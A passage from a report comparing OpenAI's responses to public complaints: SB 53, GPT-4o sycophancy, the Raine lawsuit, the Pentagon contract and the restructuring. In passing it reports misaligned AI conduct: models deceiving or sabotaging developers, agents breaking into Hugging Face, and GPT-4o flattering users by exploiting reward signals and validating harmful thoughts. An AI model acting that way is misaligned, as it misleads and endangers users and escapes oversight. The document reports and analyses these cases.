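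SB 53 also makes it more expensive for a company to break its own framework, which brings the framework closer to a costly signal, though it gives the company a reason to write the framework loosely. A developer can be fined for leaving out a specific safeguard it promised, but runs much less risk if it promised only to do what it considers sufficient.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within a week of the GPT-5.3-Codex release, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. The coding model was the first that OpenAI had treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses such a model heavily in its own work. These are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides what it can do. Midas said OpenAI had not put them in place.

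OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous on this point. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests and that OpenAI's internal safety advisers agreed. The company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

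Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. Midas argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, considered a breach especially embarrassing because the law mostly requires companies to follow a plan they wrote themselves.

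OpenAI's system card contains some of the best evidence both for and against the model's long-range autonomy. The US government's testing centre found that the model was still making discoveries after tens of hours of work, which suggests considerable autonomy. But the security company Irregular found that it solved none of the problems in a test of long, multi-stage attacks, and that it often gave up or asked for hints in other exercises. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy.

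OpenAI was cautious about GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity ability but not about its autonomy. It had no definitive proof that the model reached the High level for cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. For autonomy, it didn't require the safeguards because it lacked proof. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have been necessary even under its own reading of the framework. It monitored how its staff used the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded in the card that this would not be enough for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

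Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what the framework required, and OpenAI's reading of it has not been publicly tested. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If one found a violation, the fines could reach millions of dollars.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so they seemed to have the autonomy that OpenAI had said was missing in February. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) reports that Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about its risk levels but promised a technical report after its review. The attack does not show that the February release broke the rules, because the models involved were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex,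 but it does show that the exception stopped applying to OpenAI's strongest models within five months.

OpenAI promised in the February card to make its meaning explicit in future versions of the framework. It had not done so when it rated Astra Critical almost seven months later.

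## How OpenAI answered specific public complaints

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was about the wording of a policy, and most ChatGPT users have probably never heard of it. Other complaints about OpenAI made news around the world. This section compares five of them, from March 2023 to March 2026, by who complained, what they asked for, how quickly OpenAI acted, what it changed, whether the change lasted and what OpenAI gave up to make it.

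### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute issued an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted laboratories to use it to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. OpenAI's own *Planning for AGI and beyond* had said that independent review before training new systems might become important "at some point", and the signatories quoted this passage and said that point had come.

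On 5 April, OpenAI published a general account of its safety work but did not agree to a pause. Altman answered the letter directly on 13 April, at an MIT event. He agreed that the field needed more caution and rigour, but said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. In May he told a US Senate committee that the company had no plans to start within six months.

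On a narrow reading, OpenAI may therefore have done roughly what the letter asked without conceding anything. In May 2024, 14 months after the letter, it announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. If OpenAI had never intended to start earlier, the letter had no effect on the timing. Outsiders could not verify what OpenAI was training, and the company kept building products on GPT-4.

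OpenAI later took two steps that resemble other requests in the letter. It formed the Superalignment team that July and published its first Preparedness Framework in December. But OpenAI wrote the framework by itself, whereas the signatories had wanted shared rules and outside audits. There is no good evidence that the letter prompted either step.

The demand was also unusually hard to accept. A laboratory that paused alone would have lost ground to the others, and the signatories wanted all of them to pause together. OpenAI's refusal shows that a very large public campaign could not get it to make an expensive commitment in 2023, when it had recently begun to earn substantial revenue. It doesn't show that the company would have agreed a few years earlier.

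### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Two years later, ChatGPT's users complained about its sycophancy, or tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI could largely fix this problem in a day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model exploits quirks in the people who judge its answers instead of improving them.

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it had become excessively agreeable. Some of the flattery was dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it wrote. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

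OpenAI gave most of the dates in its second post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The date of the first post-mortem comes from a copy on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update |
| 27 April | Changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, late at night, to reduce the flattery |
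| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April | Published its first post-mortem |
| 2 May | Published a longer one |

#### How the training rewarded flattery

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets. In April it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

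A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, and they click before they know whether the advice was good. A model trained on those clicks can therefore raise its score by being more agreeable.

The numbers in this example are invented because OpenAI has not published the weights it gives its reward signals. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.6 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on clicks. The total score is a weighted average of the two signals.

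| Weight on users' clicks | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The flattering answer scores higher once clicks carry more than half the weight. Three separate changes that each moved a fifth of the weight towards what users like would together be enough to cause this, though any one of them alone would not. OpenAI's explanation was broadly similar. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

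#### What the testers noticed

OpenAI's reviews before release were mostly positive. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial was very unlikely to catch the problem, because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had just used in training.

The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while sycophancy mainly harms well-meaning users. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but no test before release measured either.

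Employees who tested the model by hand came closest to finding the fault. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users had also been more likely to return to this version every day. If so, the evidence that outweighed the testers' doubts also measured something with obvious commercial value.

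#### What OpenAI explained and promised

In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, but it did not mention the testers' doubts. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had called this account "relatively thin". Willison (2025) wrote in *2nd May 2025* that he was delighted with the second post-mortem, which reminded him of the reports engineers write after a service outage. His complaint may have had little to do with the second post-mortem, since Altman had already said on 29 April that OpenAI would share more within days.

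OpenAI made several promises in the two documents, and outsiders can check some of them.

| Promise | Public evidence that OpenAI kept it |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Good: the GPT-5 system card of August 2025 includes results |
| Let users choose among default personalities | Good: ChatGPT offered several alternatives when GPT-5 came out |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Mixed: OpenAI published test results for its October 2025 update only after the release |
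| Block launches over bad behaviour, even when user trials look good | Outsiders would need records of launch decisions |
| Give hands-on testers more weight | Outsiders would need the same records |
| Sometimes add an early trial for volunteers | No clear evidence |

In the GPT-5 system card, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, so the test was not fully independent of the training. But early measurements of real conversations also suggested that GPT-5 was less sycophantic. OpenAI had not included sycophancy among the tests on its safety evaluations hub, which it opened 12 days after the second post-mortem.

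The promise to let testers' doubts block a launch would be the hardest for OpenAI to keep, since it would sometimes have to hold back a model that users like. It is also one of the hardest to check. If OpenAI released another model despite similar objections, the public might never find out unless that release also went wrong in public.

Even so, this case is some of the clearest evidence that criticism changed what OpenAI did. The update had done well in both OpenAI's tests and its user trial, so without complaints from the wider public, OpenAI would probably have kept the model for longer. It was also monitoring usage and might eventually have noticed the problem, but that monitoring included user feedback. OpenAI made its first correction within about three days of starting the release and frankly explained its mistake within nine. The correction was easy because OpenAI still had the previous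 version, though it meant withdrawing a model that people liked by OpenAI's own measurements.

### Bringing GPT-4o back

The older version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April also had devoted users. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users were upset, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they missed its warmth and compared losing it to losing a friend.

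Altman said the next day that paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all of them, but not for free users, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. OpenAI also made GPT-5 friendlier that week. It said it had added small touches such as "Good question" and that internal tests found no increase in sycophancy.

People worried about chatbots and mental health saw users' attachment to GPT-4o as a reason to withdraw it. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic by OpenAI's own measure, and three days before releasing it, the company wrote that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI could not satisfy both these critics and the users who wanted GPT-4o back with one model for everybody. It restored access to GPT-4o almost immediately, which left a model with known faults available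 to the users most attached to it.

Altman acknowledged the conflict on 10 August, writing that most users could tell reality from fiction but a small percentage could not, and that OpenAI did not want its models to reinforce delusions in mentally fragile people. He also said that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on was a mistake. There was a safety argument for this view, since losing a chatbot overnight could distress people who depended on it. That argument supports withdrawing a model gradually and helping those users, but OpenAI set no end date when it restored the model.

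In September, OpenAI began switching some sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to models that reason before they answer. Subscribers complained again, because they had chosen GPT-4o and got a different model. OpenAI explained the system but kept it. So it did not always do what its paying users wanted, although it gave up much less by switching models than it would have by withdrawing GPT-4o.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after bringing it back. It gave 15 days' notice, which many users considered too short, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. By then OpenAI also faced several lawsuits over conversations with GPT-4o, so retiring it gave safety critics some of what they wanted. But the reason OpenAI cited was low usage, which might have been enough by itself.

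The return of GPT-4o was a success for users who wanted it back but a setback for people who wanted to protect some of those users. It would count only as a success in a simple tally of complaints answered. If OpenAI became more responsive to its users as it grew, that could have made it less responsive to the people trying to protect some of them.

### The Raine lawsuit and parental controls

Two weeks after GPT-4o returned, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT using GPT-4o. They alleged that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family, and that OpenAI rushed the model to market.

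The parents asked for damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to, among other things, verify users' ages, give parents controls over their children's accounts, alert parents when a child expressed suicidal thoughts, end conversations about methods of self-harm, and submit to quarterly independent audits.

OpenAI responded on 26 August, the day the family filed the suit. In a post that did not name them, it said its safeguards worked best in short conversations and could weaken in long ones. It promised parental controls "soon", and a week later said they would arrive within a month. It released them on 29 September, 34 days after the filing.

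A parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and turn off features such as memory and voice. OpenAI may also alert the parent if it detects signs of acute distress. The teenager has to accept the link and can later remove it, but OpenAI then notifies the parent. In January 2026, OpenAI began using people's activity on ChatGPT to estimate which users were under 18, so it could apply some protections without a parent's involvement.

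OpenAI met the request for parental controls and partly met those for alerts and age checks, but it did not agree to the quarterly audits. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, considered the company's promises vague and had called on Altman either to state plainly that ChatGPT was safe or to take it off the market. In court in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI therefore introduced the new controls without admitting that the family's complaint was justified.

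It is difficult to say how much the lawsuit itself contributed. OpenAI could not have designed parental controls in a day, so it had probably already considered them. It likely also knew the case was coming, because The New York Times published a long account of Adam's death on the same day. Pressure grew before the release, when California's and Delaware's attorneys general, whose approval mattered to OpenAI's restructuring, wrote to the company about child safety on 5 September and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into several companies' chatbots six days later. Most plausibly, the lawsuit and the publicity made the controls a higher priority for OpenAI.

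### The Pentagon contract

In July 2025, the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Intercept, which sued to obtain the paperwork, reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that the companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for uses ranging from logistics to warfare. The Pentagon then wanted to run the models on its classified networks. Anthropic would agree only if the contract prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons. OpenAI reached a deal on 27 February 2026.

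OpenAI announced the deal the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract language it published allowed use for "all lawful purposes", with some qualifications, and forbade only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

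Critics, including some OpenAI employees, saw that those terms still allowed much surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained that the contract mentioned only "private information", which left out location records, browsing histories and financial details that the government could buy from data brokers. Users left ChatGPT in protest. The data firm Sensor Tower reported a sharp rise in people deleting the app, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store rankings, according to Gamereactor's *OpenAI revises Pentagon deal after backlash*. Early reports put the rise in deletions at nearly 300%, or about four times the usual number, though that may still be a small share of ChatGPT's users.

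Altman asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to rework the contract. On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI published two more clauses. One provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. The other records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal information bought commercially. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services. In a memo that Fortune (2026) quoted, Altman wrote that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement, which had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

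#### How much the new clauses added

The new wording answered the objection about data brokers almost exactly, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that it was still too permissive. EFF pointed out that the government has for years described its collection of Americans' communications as incidental to spying on foreigners, and so not intentional. A ban on "intentional" surveillance might therefore not cover it. The group also objected to the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", because the government has interpreted those laws very loosely and resisted attempts to test its interpretations in court.

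In addition to the contract's terms, OpenAI said it would run the models on its own cloud systems, keep control of their safeguards, and involve employees with security clearance, so it could check for itself whether the Pentagon violated the agreed limits. It could also end the contract if the Pentagon broke it. These measures offer more protection than a written promise alone, but the public would have to trust OpenAI to detect a violation and act against an important customer.

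OpenAI also claimed that the contract ties the Pentagon to surveillance and weapons laws as they exist today, even if they later change. The published extract doesn't clearly establish this. It gives a version date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but otherwise mostly names long-standing laws and refers to "applicable" rules.

#### Whether OpenAI and the Pentagon signed them

OpenAI published the text of the additions, and Axios saw the same language but reported on 3 March that nobody had formally signed it. The amended contract that The Intercept later obtained is dated 27 February, so it doesn't show whether the additions were signed, and the government had blacked out its whole section on system oversight. In September 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected the company's three prohibitions, but he did not say that it contained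 the exact clauses from March.

It is unclear whether another document from the same lawsuit was a draft or a final contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that it called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom turn down the military's requests. OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that the company had rejected the wording. The government's lawyer confirmed that it was the final signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Biddle had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. If OpenAI's account is correct, it resisted a customer's request to weaken its safeguards before the public knew about it, which would be evidence of caution but not of sensitivity to criticism.

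OpenAI's assurance about the NSA did not cover US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. The journalist Poulson reports that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command at the time. The two organizations have shared a commander but are separate, so the contract did not contradict what OpenAI had said. This report has no other source for the contract.

OpenAI took some risk in reopening the deal, since the Pentagon was then threatening to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after negotiations between the two failed. But the Pentagon needed a replacement for Anthropic and insisted that it had never intended to spy on Americans. An official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance'". If the Pentagon gave up nothing it wanted, OpenAI probably sacrificed little to get the amendment.

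### The five cases compared

| Case | Complaint and request | Time to first change | What OpenAI changed | Whether it lasted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Researchers and others wanted a verifiable six-month halt to training | No change clearly due to the letter | Nothing directly; it said it was not training GPT-5 | Not applicable | None; a binding pause would have been expensive |
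| Sycophancy, April 2025 | Users wanted less flattery | About 3 days | Restored the earlier model; promised better reviews | Sycophancy tests continued in GPT-5; other promises are hard to check | Low, apart from losing an update that users had liked in trials |
| Return of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Users wanted the old model back | 1 day to a promise, 5 days to full return for subscribers | Restored it for paying users | About six months | Low, with some added risk to vulnerable users |
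| Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | Parents wanted damages, parental controls, age checks and audits | Promise the same day; controls after 34 days | Added parental controls and alerts, and later age estimates | Still expanding in January 2026 | Moderate: new features and limits on teenagers' use |
| Pentagon contract, February 2026 | Users, staff and civil liberties groups wanted firm limits on surveillance | 3 days | Published stricter clauses | OpenAI says its limits are in the signed contract; the full text is not public | Probably low |

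These delays correspond most closely to how hard each remedy was to carry out. OpenAI acted within days when it could restore a model or revise a contract, took about a month when it had to build new features, and did not accept a pause at all. The delays correspond almost as closely to how visible each issue was to users. Three of the complaints concerned people's own experience of ChatGPT, and the Pentagon deal led some users to delete it. The pause letter received enormous press coverage, but most users would not have noticed a pause in training.

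Legal exposure does not explain well how quickly OpenAI acted, since the only case that began with a lawsuit took the longest of the four that led to changes. Legal exposure may matter more for how long a change lasts. OpenAI extended its protections for teenagers over the following months, while the lawsuit was still pending and regulators were watching.

OpenAI did not publish a safety document for GPT-4.1 after researchers complained that there was none, even though a short one would have been easy to write. Few ordinary users had noticed the omission, which suggests that the visibility of a complaint matters as well as how easy the remedy is. But this is only one more case, and OpenAI also had an argument on the merits for not publishing a document for that model.

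Five cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Whether users could see the problem, whether the critics sued and whether the remedy was cheap are three yes-or-no questions, with eight combinations of answers. The five cases cover only three of these combinations, because the sycophantic update, the return of GPT-4o and the Pentagon contract all share one. None involves a problem that was obvious to users but expensive to fix, with no lawsuit. Such a case would be the best test of whether OpenAI listens to its users or merely chooses cheap remedies.

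All five complaints are also famous, and people remember a complaint partly because the company gave in or because its refusal caused a row. The comparison therefore leaves out quiet complaints that OpenAI ignored or fixed without comment. The only case from before 2025 involved by far the most expensive request, so OpenAI's quicker answers since then don't show that it had become more willing to listen.

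## The for-profit restructuring and what its opponents won

Unlike the critics in those five cases, two state officials could stop OpenAI from doing something it badly needed to do, which was to change its legal form. OpenAI's parent was a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters and charitable assets in California, and state attorneys general are the main regulators of American nonprofits. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice put it. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have challenged the restructuring in court.

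### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would have ordinary shares and keep the existing mission. The corporation would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would get shares at a price set by independent advisers, and would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

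OpenAI wrote that investors wanted conventional shares in return for the amount of money it now needed. In 2019 it had guessed that building AGI would take about $10 billion. OpenAI also complained that its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, a restriction it had advertised as a safeguard in 2019.

The directors of such a corporation only have to weigh its mission alongside profit, so the plan would have ended the mission's priority over profit. It would also have left the attorneys general with almost nothing to supervise, because they oversee charities and the charity would no longer have controlled the business.

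Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, objected within a day. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), he saw "red flags" in the missing details, such as how voting rights would be divided. He feared that a well-funded nonprofit doing good works elsewhere would let the corporation become a "normal company".

In April 2025, nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked Bonta to intervene. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets be diverted for private profit. That month, former employees, legal scholars and others wrote to both attorneys general. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI was not itself the mission. On this view, OpenAI had to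 show not only that it needed capital to build AGI, but also that the public would be better off if the charity gave up control.

### The reversal of May 2025

OpenAI dropped the plan to separate the two organizations on 5 May 2025. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman told employees that the nonprofit would stay in control, and that OpenAI had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit caps.

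Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, doubted that the nonprofit's control would mean much. In Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025), she asked how the nonprofit's purpose would govern the business if the nonprofit only appointed people and decided whether to go public. In a second letter, on 12 May, Not For Private Gain objected that the new plan created no enforceable duty to put the mission first. The group also cited reports that OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the corporation's directors.

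OpenAI settled that last point three days later in a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which answered the April petition. The company said that the nonprofit could remove directors "at any time, for any reason", and that a sale of the business or a change to its mission would need the nonprofit's consent.

This letter is also OpenAI's fullest defence of the restructuring. The company argued that the nonprofit would keep control and, as a large shareholder, become one of the best-resourced charities in history. Many potential investors had declined to invest because of the old structure, and those who did invest had required it to change soon. Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, and Meta and Google planned to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion in 2025. OpenAI argued that if it could not keep up, companies without a charitable mission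 would control AGI.

The argument has some force, because a charity that controls a failing laboratory has little influence over AGI. But it would justify almost any concession to investors, since some competitor will always have more money or be about to raise it. OpenAI also told Bonta that the corporation's directors would balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as Delaware law normally requires, but the attorneys general did not accept such balancing for safety decisions.

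### The terms of October 2025

Bonta's office signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October 2025 (California Department of Justice, 2025), and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions in the two agreements and compared the outcome with both earlier structures. The table summarizes part of that comparison.

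| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Final terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors; approves safety decisions and some major changes |
| Priority of the mission | Above all commercial interests | Balanced against shareholders' interests | Above them on safety and security; balanced otherwise |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's powers and the agreements |
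| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | A reported $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns a special class of stock that gives it the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors. It can also remove them. The other shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Assuming one vote per share, as long as the Foundation holds 26% of the stock, removing a director against its wishes would take about nine-tenths of all the other votes, including Microsoft's. Removal would get easier if the Foundation's share shrank as OpenAI issued more stock.

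The clearest improvement on OpenAI's May offer is the rule that the corporation's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The rule does not cover other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, and Not For Private Gain gave lobbying as an example.

The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation's board. It can require safeguards or halt a release, and California's agreement gives it "an effective approval right" over the corporation's safety decisions. Most of this power predates the agreement, which refers to "current practice" and to a September 2024 board resolution. OpenAI had not published that resolution when Not For Private Gain asked for it a year later. The attorneys general therefore preserved a check that might not have survived the December plan. They did not require the committee to publish its decisions,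 so outsiders cannot tell how often it objects to a release or why.

California's other conditions mostly give Bonta's office information:

- The corporation must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Its senior executives must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission or a weakening of its own right to appoint directors.
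- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties.

Bonta's office bargained for California's economy as well as for the charity. OpenAI agreed to keep both headquarters in the state, subject to the directors' legal duties, and the memorandum opens with several clauses about jobs and tax revenue. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed both safety and the promise to stay in California.

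### What the nonprofit gave up

The nonprofit's largest financial loss was its right to all profit above the caps, the value of which depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let C be the most that investors and employees could have received under the caps, and V everything the company eventually pays out. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received V − C once V exceeded C. Under the new terms, it receives 0.26V. The old terms would have given it more only if V exceeded C/0.74, or about 1.35C.

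OpenAI has not published C, so the table assumes $1 trillion. The table leaves out the nonprofit's earlier 2% stake, the warrant and any future dilution.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part, old terms | Nonprofit's part, new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

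The exchange therefore helps the nonprofit if OpenAI is moderately successful, but leaves it much worse off if AGI makes the company extraordinarily rich, which is the case the caps were meant to cover. The old right was worth less if the reports that the caps would rise every year were correct.

The warrant would restore part of the loss by giving the Foundation additional shares if OpenAI's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. From a starting valuation of $500 billion, that means roughly $5 trillion. OpenAI has not said how many shares the Foundation would receive. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this deadline would encourage the Foundation to favour speed when its safety committee ought to favour caution.

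The nonprofit also lost its claim to govern AGI. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI. Under the old terms, OpenAI could have decided not to sell AGI. After the restructuring, the Foundation can withhold AGI from sale only by using its safety powers or replacing the directors.

Replacing the corporation's directors would be awkward because the two boards have nearly the same members. A Foundation director who votes to dismiss the corporation's board is usually voting on their own seat. Horwitz's UCLA colleague Ellen Aprill told Axios that good rules still depend on "the board doing its duty", and that money is very enticing.

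California also required a majority of the corporation's directors to be independent, but let the corporation's board decide who qualifies. OpenAI had listed Adam D'Angelo as an independent director in the May letter. According to an advocacy website, *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements.

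#### The missing word "safely"

OpenAI's tax filings used to describe its mission as building AI that "safely" benefits humanity, but have since dropped the word "safely". The Report Card treats this change as part of the restructuring and cites it as a reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment to safety.

But the shorter wording is much older than the restructuring. OpenAI used it in the 2018 Charter, and said in the December 2024 plan that it had rephrased the mission years earlier without changing the goal. California's agreement preserved the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, regardless of the wording in the tax filings. The rule that safety decisions must consider only the mission is also more useful to a regulator than one word in a tax return. Still, OpenAI chose to remove the word from a public document when people were asking whether it still cared about safety.

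### Critics or attorneys general

The dates suggest the officials mattered more than the critics. Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for a year and a half. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan became public. The Markup (2025) reported that on 6 December, Bonta's office asked OpenAI how it would transfer assets that its founding documents "irrevocably dedicated" to charity. This was three weeks before OpenAI published its plan and four months before the petition. The April letters cannot have started these inquiries, though earlier complaints may have. The critics addressed both letters to the attorneys general, so they evidently also thought the officials had the power.

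Statements from the people involved are less helpful. In May, Altman credited civic leaders as well as the attorneys general, but he still needed the officials' cooperation and had good reason to be gracious to everyone. Jennings's office said OpenAI reversed course after "engagement and prompting" by the two officials, who also had an interest in taking the credit. In October, Taylor wrote that OpenAI had made "several changes" because of its talks with the attorneys general. In the letter to Bonta, OpenAI gave the petitioners much less credit, accusing them of "serious misconceptions" and of echoing its competitors.

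OpenAI's concessions are better evidence. It gave way on the charity's control and financial share and on the priority of safety, which were the focus of Jennings's review, but kept the ordinary, uncapped shares that investors wanted. Critics also wanted the mission to come first in every decision and the nonprofit to govern AGI, but the attorneys general secured neither and OpenAI did not volunteer them. This is consistent with OpenAI responding to officials who could block the deal. But the two unmet demands were also among the most burdensome for the company, which could also explain the pattern.

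A third possible explanation for part of the reversal is that OpenAI wanted to protect itself from a hostile takeover by Musk. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly for this purpose. OpenAI might therefore have given the nonprofit power over directors even if nobody had complained about safety. The officials' influence is clearest in the mission-only rule and the committee's approval rights, because a takeover defence would not have required them.

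The critics may have influenced those terms through the attorneys general. In May the critics complained that nothing would oblige the corporation to put the mission first, and by October it was obliged to, at least on safety. Drafts of the agreements or the attorneys general's internal notes might show whether the idea came from the critics' letters. Without those documents, the best-supported conclusion is that the attorneys general changed the outcome and the critics helped by an unknown amount.

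### The first year under the agreements

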